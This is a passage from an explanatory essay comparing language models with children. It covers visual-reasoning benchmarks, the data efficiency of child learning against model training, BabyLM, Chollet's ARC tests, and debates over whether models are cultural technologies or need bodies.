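Three tests from 2026 cover more of children's visual skills. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 questions of 22 kinds, based on textbooks for children under twelve and standard tests of visual development. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who wrote the Nature comment.) The questions include finding two identical figures, following a line through a tangle, and counting blocks in a stack where some are hidden. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ten kinds of task, with 50 questions for each kind. *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduced KidGym, a set of simple computer games. Its twelve tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, are inspired by the Wechsler scales, the family of tests used to assess ConceptNet.

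| Test | People who set the standard | Their score | Best model | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, all questions | 16 adults | 94.1 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7 |
| KidVis, average | 3 children aged 6 to 7 | 95.3 | GPT-5 | 67.3 |
| KidGym, visual reasoning | adults aged 20 to 25 | 100 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 |

All three tests show a large gap between models and people, but they are less informative about children than their names suggest. KidGym tested no children. KidVis tested only three, who may have been unusually good at puzzles or unusually patient. One KidVis task is reading a clock, which takes teaching as well as sight.

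BabyVision has a better sample of children, but their test was very short. Twenty children at each of the ages three, six, ten and twelve had 45 minutes to answer 20 questions. Most of the leading models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, a difference of about four questions. All the children came from one school, so the exact age that Gemini's score matches is uncertain.

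These results also show that the test is harder than its name implies. The three-year-olds must have averaged less than 80%, because Gemini scored higher than they did while finishing 20 points behind the six-year-olds. Yet Chen and colleagues write that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks effortlessly. Some of the questions would challenge most adults. The adults in the study, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, got 78% on matching a cube to its unfolded pattern and 80% on finding two identical figures.

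On other tasks, the adults made few or no mistakes, and the models did badly. The adults counted every stack of blocks correctly, whereas Gemini counted 20.5% correctly, and no other model did much better. In one question, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini matched the newspaper to the right bin, but switched lines at a crossing and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. On the whole test, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

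KidVis has similar results for lines. GPT-5 scored lowest on following them, at 48 out of 100, and highest on visual memory, at 82. Wang and colleagues also found that models often described what a picture would usually show instead of what it did show. A model shown a cat with five legs, for example, might describe it as having four. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake with the transparent bag of popcorn, when it gave an answer that fit the familiar version of the story despite the changed detail.

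The KidGym results help separate seeing from other abilities. In one task, the player ranks animals by a made-up rule, such as that faster animals are heavier. At the hardest level, GPT-5 succeeded in 94% of rounds and GPT-4o in 8%, which was close to chance. In another task, the player puts together four pieces of an abstract pattern. At the easiest level, GPT-5 succeeded in 30% of rounds and GPT-4o in 26%, when guessing would have given 25%. In the year or so between the two models, OpenAI made great progress on following a strange new rule and almost none on the abstract puzzle.

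Models found it easier to fill in part of a recognisable picture. OpenAI's o3 found the missing piece of an animal or other familiar object 83% of the time at the easiest level. Ye and colleagues conclude that models struggle particularly with pictures that have no obvious name or meaning. Models also found counting difficult. The task was to collect a given number of items from piles of one to three, which people did perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 72% of the time at the easiest level, GPT-5 36% and GPT-4o never.

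GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 40 on KidVis and GPT-5 scored 67, so the gap with children has narrowed. None of the three tests included GPT-4V. The newest systems tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, date from late 2025. Models still lagged behind children in visual skills then, two years after GPT-4V, though they had become very good at many tasks that look harder. The tests don't cover models released during 2026, so they don't establish whether those models have caught up with six-year-olds.

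### What gets lost between the picture and the answer

Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck". On their account, a multimodal model turns a picture into something like language before reasoning about it, and loses whatever language cannot express. It can keep "a red car on a road" but loses the exact curve of an edge or the point where two lines cross. A person can compare the outlines of two shapes directly, but a model compares two descriptions, which may be the same even when the shapes differ slightly.

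The models' written reasoning fits this account. When Gemini had to find the missing piece of a hexagonal pattern, it described the candidates as having a "shoulder" or a narrow "neck" and chose the wrong one. Chen and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 similar questions, rewarding it for correct answers. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score for following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that such training mainly improves reasoning in words, which doesn't help much with following a tangled line.

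Words may not be the whole problem. A model turns an image into lists of numbers, which can in principle hold details that no sentence would. And if having to reason in words were the main problem, one might expect models to do better by drawing. Chen and colleagues gave 280 of the questions to three image generators, which could mark the answer on the picture. The best, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and none of the three solved a maze. Drawing clearly didn't solve the problem, though these scores are not directly comparable with the others because the questions and marking differed.

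Wang and colleagues suggest an earlier cause. Many multimodal models cut an image into a grid of small squares and process each square as a unit. A long line becomes a series of fragments, and the model has to work out which fragment continues which. This is a plausible explanation for why models jump from one line to another at a crossing, but Wang and colleagues have not tested it by changing how a model divides its images.

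Some failures seem to depend on the size of the picture. When Ye and colleagues enlarged each cell of the counting game from 64 to 96 pixels across, o3's success rate at the easiest level rose from 30% to 59%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 54% to 79%. A model that could not count would not have improved so much. GPT-4o stayed at zero even with the larger cells. People did not need the enlargement. The models' difficulty probably has several causes that differ between tasks.

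### What follows from the fact that blind people are intelligent

People blind from birth cannot do any of these picture puzzles, but they are still generally intelligent. Turing made a similar point when he cited Helen Keller to argue that a child machine would not need eyes. A low score on BabyVision therefore cannot by itself show that a model lacks general intelligence.

Unlike a blind person, GPT-4V receives the picture, but its image encoder may lose the fine detail. The rest of the model would then be in roughly the position of someone with poor eyesight, who may reason well about what she can make out. The improvement with larger pictures suggests that some of the models' counting failures happen for this reason.

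Blindness does not excuse every failure on a visual test, however. Blind people learn about space through touch and movement. Someone who cannot see a stack of blocks can feel how many there are and work out that one must be supporting another. If a model fails to count hidden blocks because it cannot represent how solid objects fit together, it has a problem with spatial reasoning, which is more serious than poor vision.

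A tester can tell these cases apart by giving the same problem in another form. The tester would let a blind person feel the blocks, and would give a language model a precise description in words, such as the position of every visible block. If the model then answered correctly, its difficulty would have been with seeing. If it still failed, its difficulty would be with space, and the comparison with blindness would no longer explain the failure.

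KiVA is partly such a test. GPT-4V could often identify a change, and the models still got some puzzles wrong after the researchers had told them the rule. These errors look more like failures to apply a rule than failures to see, although misreading the pictures could have caused some of them, since the models still had to look at the new object and choose between three pictures. A cleaner test would ask in words how many cups there will be if there are two and one more appears, and GPT-4 would surely have answered that correctly.

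Blind people also know that they cannot see, and a person who could not make out a picture would normally say so. Yiu and colleagues included some puzzles in which nothing changed, and they always offered "no change" as an option. GPT-4V noticed this reliably only when the question was about size. Two other models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS, reported a change every time. A model that reports a change that never happened is misjudging its own evidence, which would matter whatever sense the evidence came through.

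The visual failures do reduce the range of tasks a model can do, but blindness prevents a person from doing many of the same tasks. For someone who cares most about learning new things, the letter strings matter more than the mazes. They involve no pictures, so poor visual processing cannot explain why the models' scores fell when the alphabet changed and the children's did not.

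## Does it count against a model that a child learns from far less?

The children who solved the letter puzzles equally well in every alphabet were seven to nine years old. By that age a child has heard between 14 million and 63 million words, whereas developers train large language models on trillions. Children therefore appear to have far greater sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Critics conclude that the models lack the main component of intelligence. Defenders answer that it doesn't matter how a system acquired its abilities.

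### How big is the gap?

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues to estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. OpenAI has not disclosed how much text it used to train GPT-4, so the best available comparison is with another 2023 system, Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens according to the same paper.

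| Child's age | Words heard so far | Llama 2's training tokens for each word the child has heard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 to 35 million | 57,000 to 200,000 |
| 10 | 20 to 70 million | 29,000 to 100,000 |

An English token is about three-quarters of a word on average, so the ratios would be about a quarter lower in words.

Published estimates of the gap disagree. Warstadt and colleagues put it at three or four orders of magnitude, or 1,000 to 10,000 times. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) puts it at five to six orders. Both reports estimate that a child encounters less than 100 million words by age 13. Llama 2's training data is 20,000 times that, a little over four orders of magnitude. A gap of five to six orders would require a model trained on at least 10 trillion words. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh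 Patel's website, compares newer models with adults. It estimates that a person takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood and that a leading model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions, and it calls the difference close to a million-fold. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the difference would be 500,000-fold.

These ratios don't account for how much each learner ends up knowing. GPT-4 could answer questions about contract law and organic chemistry, and a ten-year-old would have to read a great deal before she could do the same. Some of the trillions of words therefore went toward knowledge that children don't have. But the models also did worse than children on tasks that need almost no knowledge, such as the letter strings, and the models' extra knowledge doesn't explain that.

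### Evolution, the senses and the size of the brain

A common defence of the models is that a child does not start from nothing. Evolution shaped her brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts from random parameters, so perhaps most of the model's training only makes up for what the child inherited. The essay argues that the genome is too small to hold much. It puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, only 1 to 2% of which codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Three billion base pairs at two bits each would fit in less than one gigabyte, which strengthens the point. Evolution also works slowly. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that evolution can record only features of the world that stay the same for a very long time, and that people share most of this inherited knowledge with other primates.

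So a child cannot inherit anything like a trained network, but she can inherit a good way of learning, which may take little space to describe. This might well explain why children need so little data, but it does not show that they need more data than they seem to.

Counting everything else the child sees, hears and handles may be a larger correction. The essay estimates that this would bring her total to between tens and hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the total were 100 billion, Llama 2 would have had only 20 times as much. There is no agreed way to convert such experience into tokens, though, so the correction could be much larger or smaller.

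The essay replies that people who are born blind or deaf miss much of this experience and are just as intelligent. Mueller and colleagues likewise note that blind children learn language largely without trouble, although they cite evidence that sight speeds it up. The case of blind children is a strong argument against the idea that children do well because of how much they see. The essay also says that deaf people who sign and read take in far less language than hearing people. This is less convincing, because signed conversation is language too, and a deaf child whose family signs fluently may get as much language as a hearing child.

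Size might also matter, because larger models learn more from the same text. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and the essay puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. To see how much a bigger model could help, it uses a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022. With their published exponents, it is:

`loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28`

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, A and B are constants, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. If developers split their computing budget between N and D in the best way, the middle term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the last one. Unlimited parameters would make the middle term vanish. The last term could then grow to 1.82 times its size before the loss returned to its old level, so D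 could shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which the essay rounds to 10. Either figure is tiny beside a gap of 20,000. But the formula only describes networks of the present kind, and the essay concludes that people must be on a different curve.

In-context learning is a better defence. When a woman learns a new card game in ten minutes, nobody counts her childhood as practice. By the same reasoning, we should count only the examples a trained model needs for a new task, and GPT-4 often needed five or fewer. The essay objects that even well-trained models are slow to acquire lasting skills. Developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples for a single skill and have a model try one problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas an educated person can learn a programming language with far less teaching. This describes training after 2023 better than GPT-4's, but the contrast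 holds for both. A child can retain what she learns from a few examples, whereas a model given the same examples in a prompt loses what it learned once the prompt is gone.

### Models on a child's ration of words

In 2023 Warstadt and colleagues ran the first BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train the best language model on no more words than a child might hear. One track allowed 100 million words and another 10 million, which they equate with what a child hears in the first two to five years of life. More than half of the text they supplied was speech, such as conversations and film subtitles. Teams submitted 162 models.

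The competition used several sets of tests. BLiMP checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. GLUE tests comprehension, for example with questions about whether one sentence follows from another. MSGS checks whether a model generalises by grammatical features or by superficial ones, such as word position. The overall score included some extra grammar and dialogue questions.

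| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT, winner of the larger track | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| ELC-BERT, winner of the smaller track | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Organisers' best starting model | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

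ELC-BERT, trained on only about as many words as a child encounters, had a better overall score than Llama 2, one of the leading open models of 2023, and came within about 3% of human performance on BLiMP. This impressive result suggests that a network can learn most of English grammar without trillions of words. But ELC-BERT's lead comes from MSGS. It did worse than Llama 2 on GLUE, even though its developers had trained it further on each GLUE task, while Llama 2 had only examples in its prompt. When the organisers tested their own small models on GLUE without extra training, the models did no better than chance.

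ELC-BERT also went over its text more than 450 times. It processed about 44 billion words in all, and a child who heard 7 million a year would need over 6,000 years to hear that many. People do replay some memories, as Warstadt and colleagues point out, but surely not every sentence they have ever heard. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues found that the models trained with the most computation generally scored best. A model can evidently make up for a shortage of text, up to a point, by doing more computation on the text it has. By 2025 the rules allowed only ten passes through the text, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), though teams could still use as much computing power as they liked.

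The organisers also hoped to learn why children are so efficient. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) quotes their list of possible reasons, which includes the senses, interaction with other people and innate assumptions about language. Adding these to the models has mostly not worked. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried ordering the training material in some way, for instance from easy to hard, and few saw consistent gains. In 2024, no entry trained on images as well as text beat the organisers' own models. A later track let a small model learn by interacting with a larger one, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that none of its entries beat those in the main 100-million-word track.

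These failures don't show that sight and conversation are useless to children. The 2024 image collection consisted of captioned photographs, which are a poor substitute for a parent pointing at a dog. Warstadt and colleagues also suspect that current networks are badly designed for combining different kinds of input. BabyLM tested only a small part of what a child learns, and nobody claims that ELC-BERT could follow a made-up instruction as GPT-4 could, let alone work out how a new machine works.

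### Chollet's definition

Chollet's 2019 paper makes efficiency the definition of intelligence. On his account, a system is intelligent to the extent that it turns what it starts with, and what it experiences, into new skills at tasks that call for adaptation. In simplified form, his formula is:

`intelligence = average over tasks of (value × skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)`

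- Value is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task.
- Skill is the level a learner must reach to count as having solved it.
- Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that the learner could not get from its starting state together with the simplest program that does perfectly in training.
- Priors are the share of the solution already present in the learner at the start.
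- Experience is the relevant information, new to the learner, that it receives along the way.

The full formula also covers the courses of training that would bring the learner to the required skill, each weighted by its probability. Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty by the length of the shortest computer program that would do a certain job. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate an exact score for GPT-4 or for a child.

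Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that the point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A learner that had kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. Chollet uses the example to show that the simplest rule that fits past data may leave out information needed for future cases.

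"High skill is not high intelligence", Chollet writes, and an example with invented numbers shows why skill gained from a great deal of data scores low. Suppose one learner starts with a tenth of the solution to a task, gets three-tenths from practice and supplies the remaining six-tenths by generalising. If we set value and skill at 1, it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. Another learner reaches the same skill, but its makers have already trained it on closely related tasks. It starts with 0.9 of the solution, gets 0.05 from practice and supplies the last 0.05 by generalising, so it scores 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05. The two would get the same mark in an exam, but the first learner's score here is nearly thirty times higher.

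In this formula, Chollet counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner. Recipes in a model's training data therefore don't count against it on a geometry puzzle, and the ratio of Llama 2's word count to a child's can't be used directly. He does count repeated material against a slow learner that is still learning from it.

It is also unclear what counts as the learner in GPT-4's case. Chollet separates an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen copy of its skill at one task. In his example, the procedure that trains a network to play a game is the intelligent system, and the finished network is the skill program. By analogy, OpenAI's training procedure would be the learner and GPT-4 the skill program. But this analogy is too simple, because the finished model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt (in-context learning).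 One can treat the model and its prompt together as a learner, but then everything the model acquired in training becomes part of its priors, which are enormous.

Chollet does not present his definition as the only valid one, and he mentions that others might prefer to measure efficiency in time, energy or computation. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that acquiring skills efficiently covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. That seems reasonable, because a retired judge who learns slowly may still have excellent judgment, and it would be odd for an account of her intelligence to leave this out.

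### One puzzle, a few examples

Chollet designed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to go with the definition. It is meant to be fair because it assumes only what developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as the ideas that objects persist, some things pursue goals, small numbers can be counted, and one thing can be inside another. It uses no words or familiar symbols.

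Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the left-hand grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. The right-hand grid is the same, except that any black area completely surrounded by green has turned yellow. The solver then gets a new grid with green lines and has to produce its partner, cell by cell. Most people see the rule at once. The models of 2023 usually received the grids as rows of numbers, one number per colour. That year, Xu and colleagues reported in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* that GPT-4 solved 13 of 50 particularly simple ARC puzzles given in this form.

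The original puzzles are too hard for young children. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024), in *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*, made two easier sets of eight puzzles each and took them to a science museum in Amsterdam. Each puzzle had only one example pair. The Simple set used three-by-three grids and ideas such as colour and position, while the Concept set used five-by-five grids and ideas such as inside and outside. After exclusions, 144 people and 26 models did the Simple set, and 88 people and 20 models did the Concept set. The models included a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The table gives the average percentages correct.

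| Puzzle set | Ages 3–5 | Ages 6–8 | Ages 9–11 | Ages 12 and over | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 17.2 | 49.8 | 73.9 | 80.4 | 33.2 |
| Concept | not tested | 56.2 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 11.9 |

The average model did better than the three- to five-year-olds on the Simple set and worse than all the older groups. That average is a poor guide to GPT-4's performance, because most of the other models were open models, many of them small. The GPT models were among the best, and only one other model equalled GPT-4 on the Concept set. But every model failed the same three of the eight Concept puzzles, so GPT-4 cannot have scored more than 62.5%, while nine- to eleven-year-olds averaged 74%.

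The mistakes are more revealing. Models often copied one of the grids they had been shown, and so did young children. Older children and adults tended to find the right idea but make an error in applying it, such as using the wrong colour. Models rarely made that kind of mistake. They often merged the grids mechanically instead, and some even did arithmetic on the colour codes, subtracting teal (4) from purple (6) to get orange (2). Children couldn't make that mistake because they never saw the numbers. The number format may have encouraged models to merge grids, although the version of GPT-4 that also received the pictures often did so too.

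Two puzzles could also be solved just by deleting certain rows or columns. Among people who solved them, 82% used the idea of inside and outside, but only one of the models' seven correct answers did. Seven answers are too few to settle anything, and the museum was noisy, with some parents helping their children. Even so, the study provides little evidence that a 2023 model, once trained, could learn a new visual rule from one example as well as a schoolchild.

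### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

Later models did far better. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests and verifies scores, calls the original set ARC-AGI-1. The foundation reported that GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% that December, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a verified score of 98%, at 52 cents a puzzle.

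ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. Leading models at first scored in single digits, and Google announced a verified 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. People can complete all of the games. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

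In September the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7%. This is the figure to compare with the others because it comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The same model scored 99.9% on another harness, which had features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, so a score can depend heavily on the harness.

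Gopnik said language models could not learn how an unfamiliar thing works by trying it out, and the games test something close to that. A system that scores 62.7% is doing a good deal of this kind of learning, and with few actions. So the models of 2026 can learn efficiently within a task, at least in small artificial worlds.

But ARC scores measure only part of Chollet's formula. They show the skill a system reached from a few examples or actions, but not how much of the solution it started with. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, OpenAI had trained the early o3 on 75% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1's public training set, and laboratories do not publish enough about their training data for anyone to estimate how much similar practice later models have had. People have had some practice too, since many have played video games, but hardly on that scale. The price per puzzle doesn't measure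 prior practice, because it reflects computation, not data. Success on ARC also hasn't carried over to every test of the same ability. The models tested in *ARCANA* (2026), a new set of problems about abstraction and analogy, solved some of the problems but scored below people. They included GPT-5.2, which is older than GPT-6 Astra.

None of this changes the conclusion about GPT-4, which could not solve most of the simple puzzles. But the later scores are evidence against the view that a system trained on text could never learn a new rule from a few examples.

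### The slow chess master

In their Nature comment, Chen and colleagues argue that needing far more data than a child does not make a model less intelligent once it has learned. They compare it to a chess master who took ten years to reach her standard but plays as well as one who took a single year.

If intelligence is a level of skill, the reply succeeds. It also fits the way people use these systems. The essay on the data black hole treats the gap as real and important but concedes that inefficient training can still be worth the money. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before writing one would never have a career, but a model needs to do that reading only once and can then work for millions of people.

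If intelligence is the ability to gain skill, the reply fails. Most of us would think the master who learned chess in a year is more likely than the slow one to be good at a different game within a month. Their chess games don't show this difference, because the rules stay the same and the slow master never has to start again.

One could test the masters on a new arrangement of the pieces. If both adapted equally well, the slow master's extra nine years should not count against her. It seems fairest to judge a model the same way. Its trillions of words of training count against its intelligence only if it still needs a great many examples when it meets something new. GPT-4 did not always need many, as its success with unfamiliar instructions showed. But it was less accurate when a cipher used an uncommon shift, and it failed most of the simple ARC puzzles. In those cases it resembled a master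 who had memorised a great many games but could not adapt when the pieces were rearranged.

The reply also creates a difficulty for Chen and colleagues, because they count children as generally intelligent. They can point out that a four-year-old already talks, gets around and understands a good deal about other people. But she cannot read, so she would fail the lowest of their tiers of evidence. The more natural reason for calling her intelligent is how quickly she is learning, and if we accept the example of the chess masters, we have to ignore that.

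## Is a language model a thinker, or a tool for passing on what people know?

Gopnik thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a language model is more intelligent than a child, as we might ask about the two chess masters, who are both people who learned to play chess. In her column for the Association for Psychological Science, she wrote that asking whether GPT-3 is intelligent is like asking whether the University of California's library is. The library contains far more knowledge than a four-year-old does, but it is neither smarter nor stupider than she is.

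### Passing on knowledge and finding things out

Gopnik calls language models cultural technologies, grouping them with writing, print and internet search. Cosma Shalizi's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture gets from one mind to another. People teach each other to use both ploughs and printing presses, but only the press changes how they teach. On this view, when GPT-4 explains photosynthesis, it is passing on knowledge from the people who wrote about it. Gopnik does not mean the term as an insult. Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, think early printing helped bring about the Protestant Reformation, and that language models may change societies as much.

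The view depends on a contrast between passing on knowledge and seeking the truth. Perception, causal learning and scientific theories all use data from the world to infer what produced it. A child does this when she works out which blocks start a machine, and she can change her mind if the next block surprises her. Faithfully passing on a belief or skill, by contrast, doesn't require the belief to be true or the skill to be useful.

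Children rely on both imitation and innovation. They often copy every step of an action they have watched, including steps that do nothing, which psychologists call overimitation. Copying spreads complicated skills quickly, but a child who doesn't know which steps matter can't adapt when circumstances change. Yiu and colleagues point out that a society needs innovation to produce things worth imitating, and imitation so that each person doesn't have to start from scratch.

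They accept that transmission can produce modestly new things. Wikipedia's editors write articles that none of them could have written alone, and someone who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller one will reach a higher shelf. They use "innovation" for things that go further beyond what people already know. They argue that training a model to match existing text does nothing to direct it toward the truth. They dislike the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements because it implies that the model can otherwise distinguish true from false.

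Researchers who think this way gave children's tests to language models to find out which abilities a learner can get from other people's words alone. If a model trained only on text can do a task, text is enough for that ability. If it can't, the ability may require contact with the world.

### From libraries to markets

Unlike a library, GPT-4 writes paragraphs that nobody has written before. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) address this difference in their Science article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by adding markets and bureaucracies to the comparison. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know and want. None of them knows all of it, and people can act on the price without understanding how it came about. Few people think that a market has a mind, even though its prices are new information.

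Such summaries leave things out. A price, for example, may not reflect the harm that carbon emissions do. Farrell and colleagues think a language model is a similarly incomplete summary of human writing, one that people can question and rearrange. Someone who asks it for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

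Shalizi explains a language model's responses without mentioning minds. A language model treats different-looking passages as similar, so it can respond sensibly to a prompt that appears nowhere in its training data. If a user tells it to be an agent, it produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. Shalizi thinks fearing such a system makes about as much sense as fearing that library card catalogues will run wild.

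He also retells a story about one of the first AI programs. In January 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were still waiting for a computer, so they gave index cards to Simon's wife, his three children (aged nine, eleven and thirteen) and some graduate students. Each person carried out one part of the program, and together they proved theorems in logic. The story shows that a group can produce a proof that none of its members worked out. But a brain also consists of parts that understand nothing, so the story could also make people more willing to believe that a machine can think.

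Human brains seek the truth, and Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not. But they deny that more data and computing power will turn language models into agents. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay that builds on their article, repeats that it is a category error to see these models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

### Has the view stood up?

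Farrell and colleagues expect a model to be most accurate in situations common in its training data, and least accurate in rare or new ones. GPT-4's trouble with unusual ciphers fits this well. GPT-4 scored close to the children on the tool problems, which fits less well with Yiu and colleagues' prediction that these problems would require more than imitation.

That prediction was a fair test because they said beforehand which task required innovation. If they had decided afterwards, the view would have been impossible to refute, because they could have said that any task a text-trained model failed required innovation and any task it passed required only imitation.

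New mathematical results produced by models since 2023 are harder to explain on this view, because a model can't have copied a proof that nobody had written. A defender of the view could reply that one can find and check a proof without learning anything about the outside world. A new theorem would then show that a model can go beyond its sources, but not that it could work out how an unfamiliar machine operates. It would be weaker to reply that the model only combined known methods, as with the taller ladder, because a great deal of good mathematics does the same, and many mathematicians would then count as imitators too.

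The ARC-AGI-3 games test something closer to that, and GPT-6 Astra did well on them. Such results count against Gopnik's view when it is applied to the models of 2026. They count less against her claim about training on text, because developers now also train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. Yiu and colleagues had said that some systems that learn from rewards come closer to seeking the truth.

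### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, test the view that a model is only a cultural technology by asking where its words get their meaning. If the view is right, a model's words can mean something only because people meant something by the words in its training data. A photocopy of a Shakespeare biography refers to Shakespeare in this borrowed way, even if the copier made it by accident.

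Lederman and Mahowald first show that borrowed meaning can extend to new sentences. A simple program could replace the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it means something because its words and structure come from human writing. They think language models do something similar on a larger scale. The models write intelligible text because they were trained on people's intelligible writing, and they would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

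A new name is harder to explain if a language model only passes on what people know. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and then state facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take this to be Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name cannot have inherited its meaning from the training data.

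Could the meaning have come from some other person? They consider four candidates and find a difficulty with each:

- The people who rated the model's answers. But models without this tuning also seem to write meaningful text.
- The model's makers. But two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's copy wrote anything meaningful.
- The user. But the same prompt could have come from a random process, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
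- The reader. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising candidate, but it threatens to make a sentence that the wind blew into the sand meaningful too.

They find it simpler to say that GPT-4 intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. For example, we can predict what a woman will do far more simply by assuming that she wants coffee than by describing her cells. But assuming that an apple wants to reach the ground predicts its fall no better than gravity does. They argue that anyone who gives this theory some credence should take the new name as some evidence that GPT-4 had intentions.

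The evidence that GPT-4 had intentions is thin, however. It rests on one conversation and on the assumption that models would pass a harder test, naming the parts of a newly drawn picture. One of GPT-4's clues was a famous pamphlet in defence of the third estate. The best-known such pamphlet is by the abbé Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution. GPT-4 may therefore have mixed up two men, and there is no evidence that it had settled on either before it began writing. Even if it did have intentions, that would not make it generally intelligent, because dogs have intentions too.

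### Does a mind need a body?

The children Gopnik describes learn by handling things, which a language model cannot do. In their Nature comment, Chen and colleagues reply that requiring a body for intelligence is a bias we apply only to machines. In examples quoted by Daily Nous, they argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking remained just as intelligent when he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Johnson reports that they also mention the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. They say that lacking this ability does not make humans any less generally intelligent.

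Will Conner, who says he is no expert, answered in the comments on Daily Nous that Hawking had a body and acted in the world, though with technical help for most of his adult life. Hawking also had an ordinary childhood and learned about objects and people as other children do. His case shows that someone can keep thinking brilliantly after losing most of his movement, but not that anyone could acquire such a mind without ever having acted on anything. We would probably assume that the alien, too, had a history of dealing with its own surroundings.

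Conner explains that people who think intelligence requires a body mostly care about feedback, the ability to do something, see what happens and adjust. Feedback may not require a physical body. A program that writes code, runs it and reads the error message gets feedback of a kind, and so does a player of a computer game. In an ordinary conversation in 2023, GPT-4 got very little feedback beyond what its users told it.

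Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed a problem with the charge of bias. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, their own definition refers to human bodies, and they cannot easily blame their critics for doing the same.

### The oracle and the four-year-old

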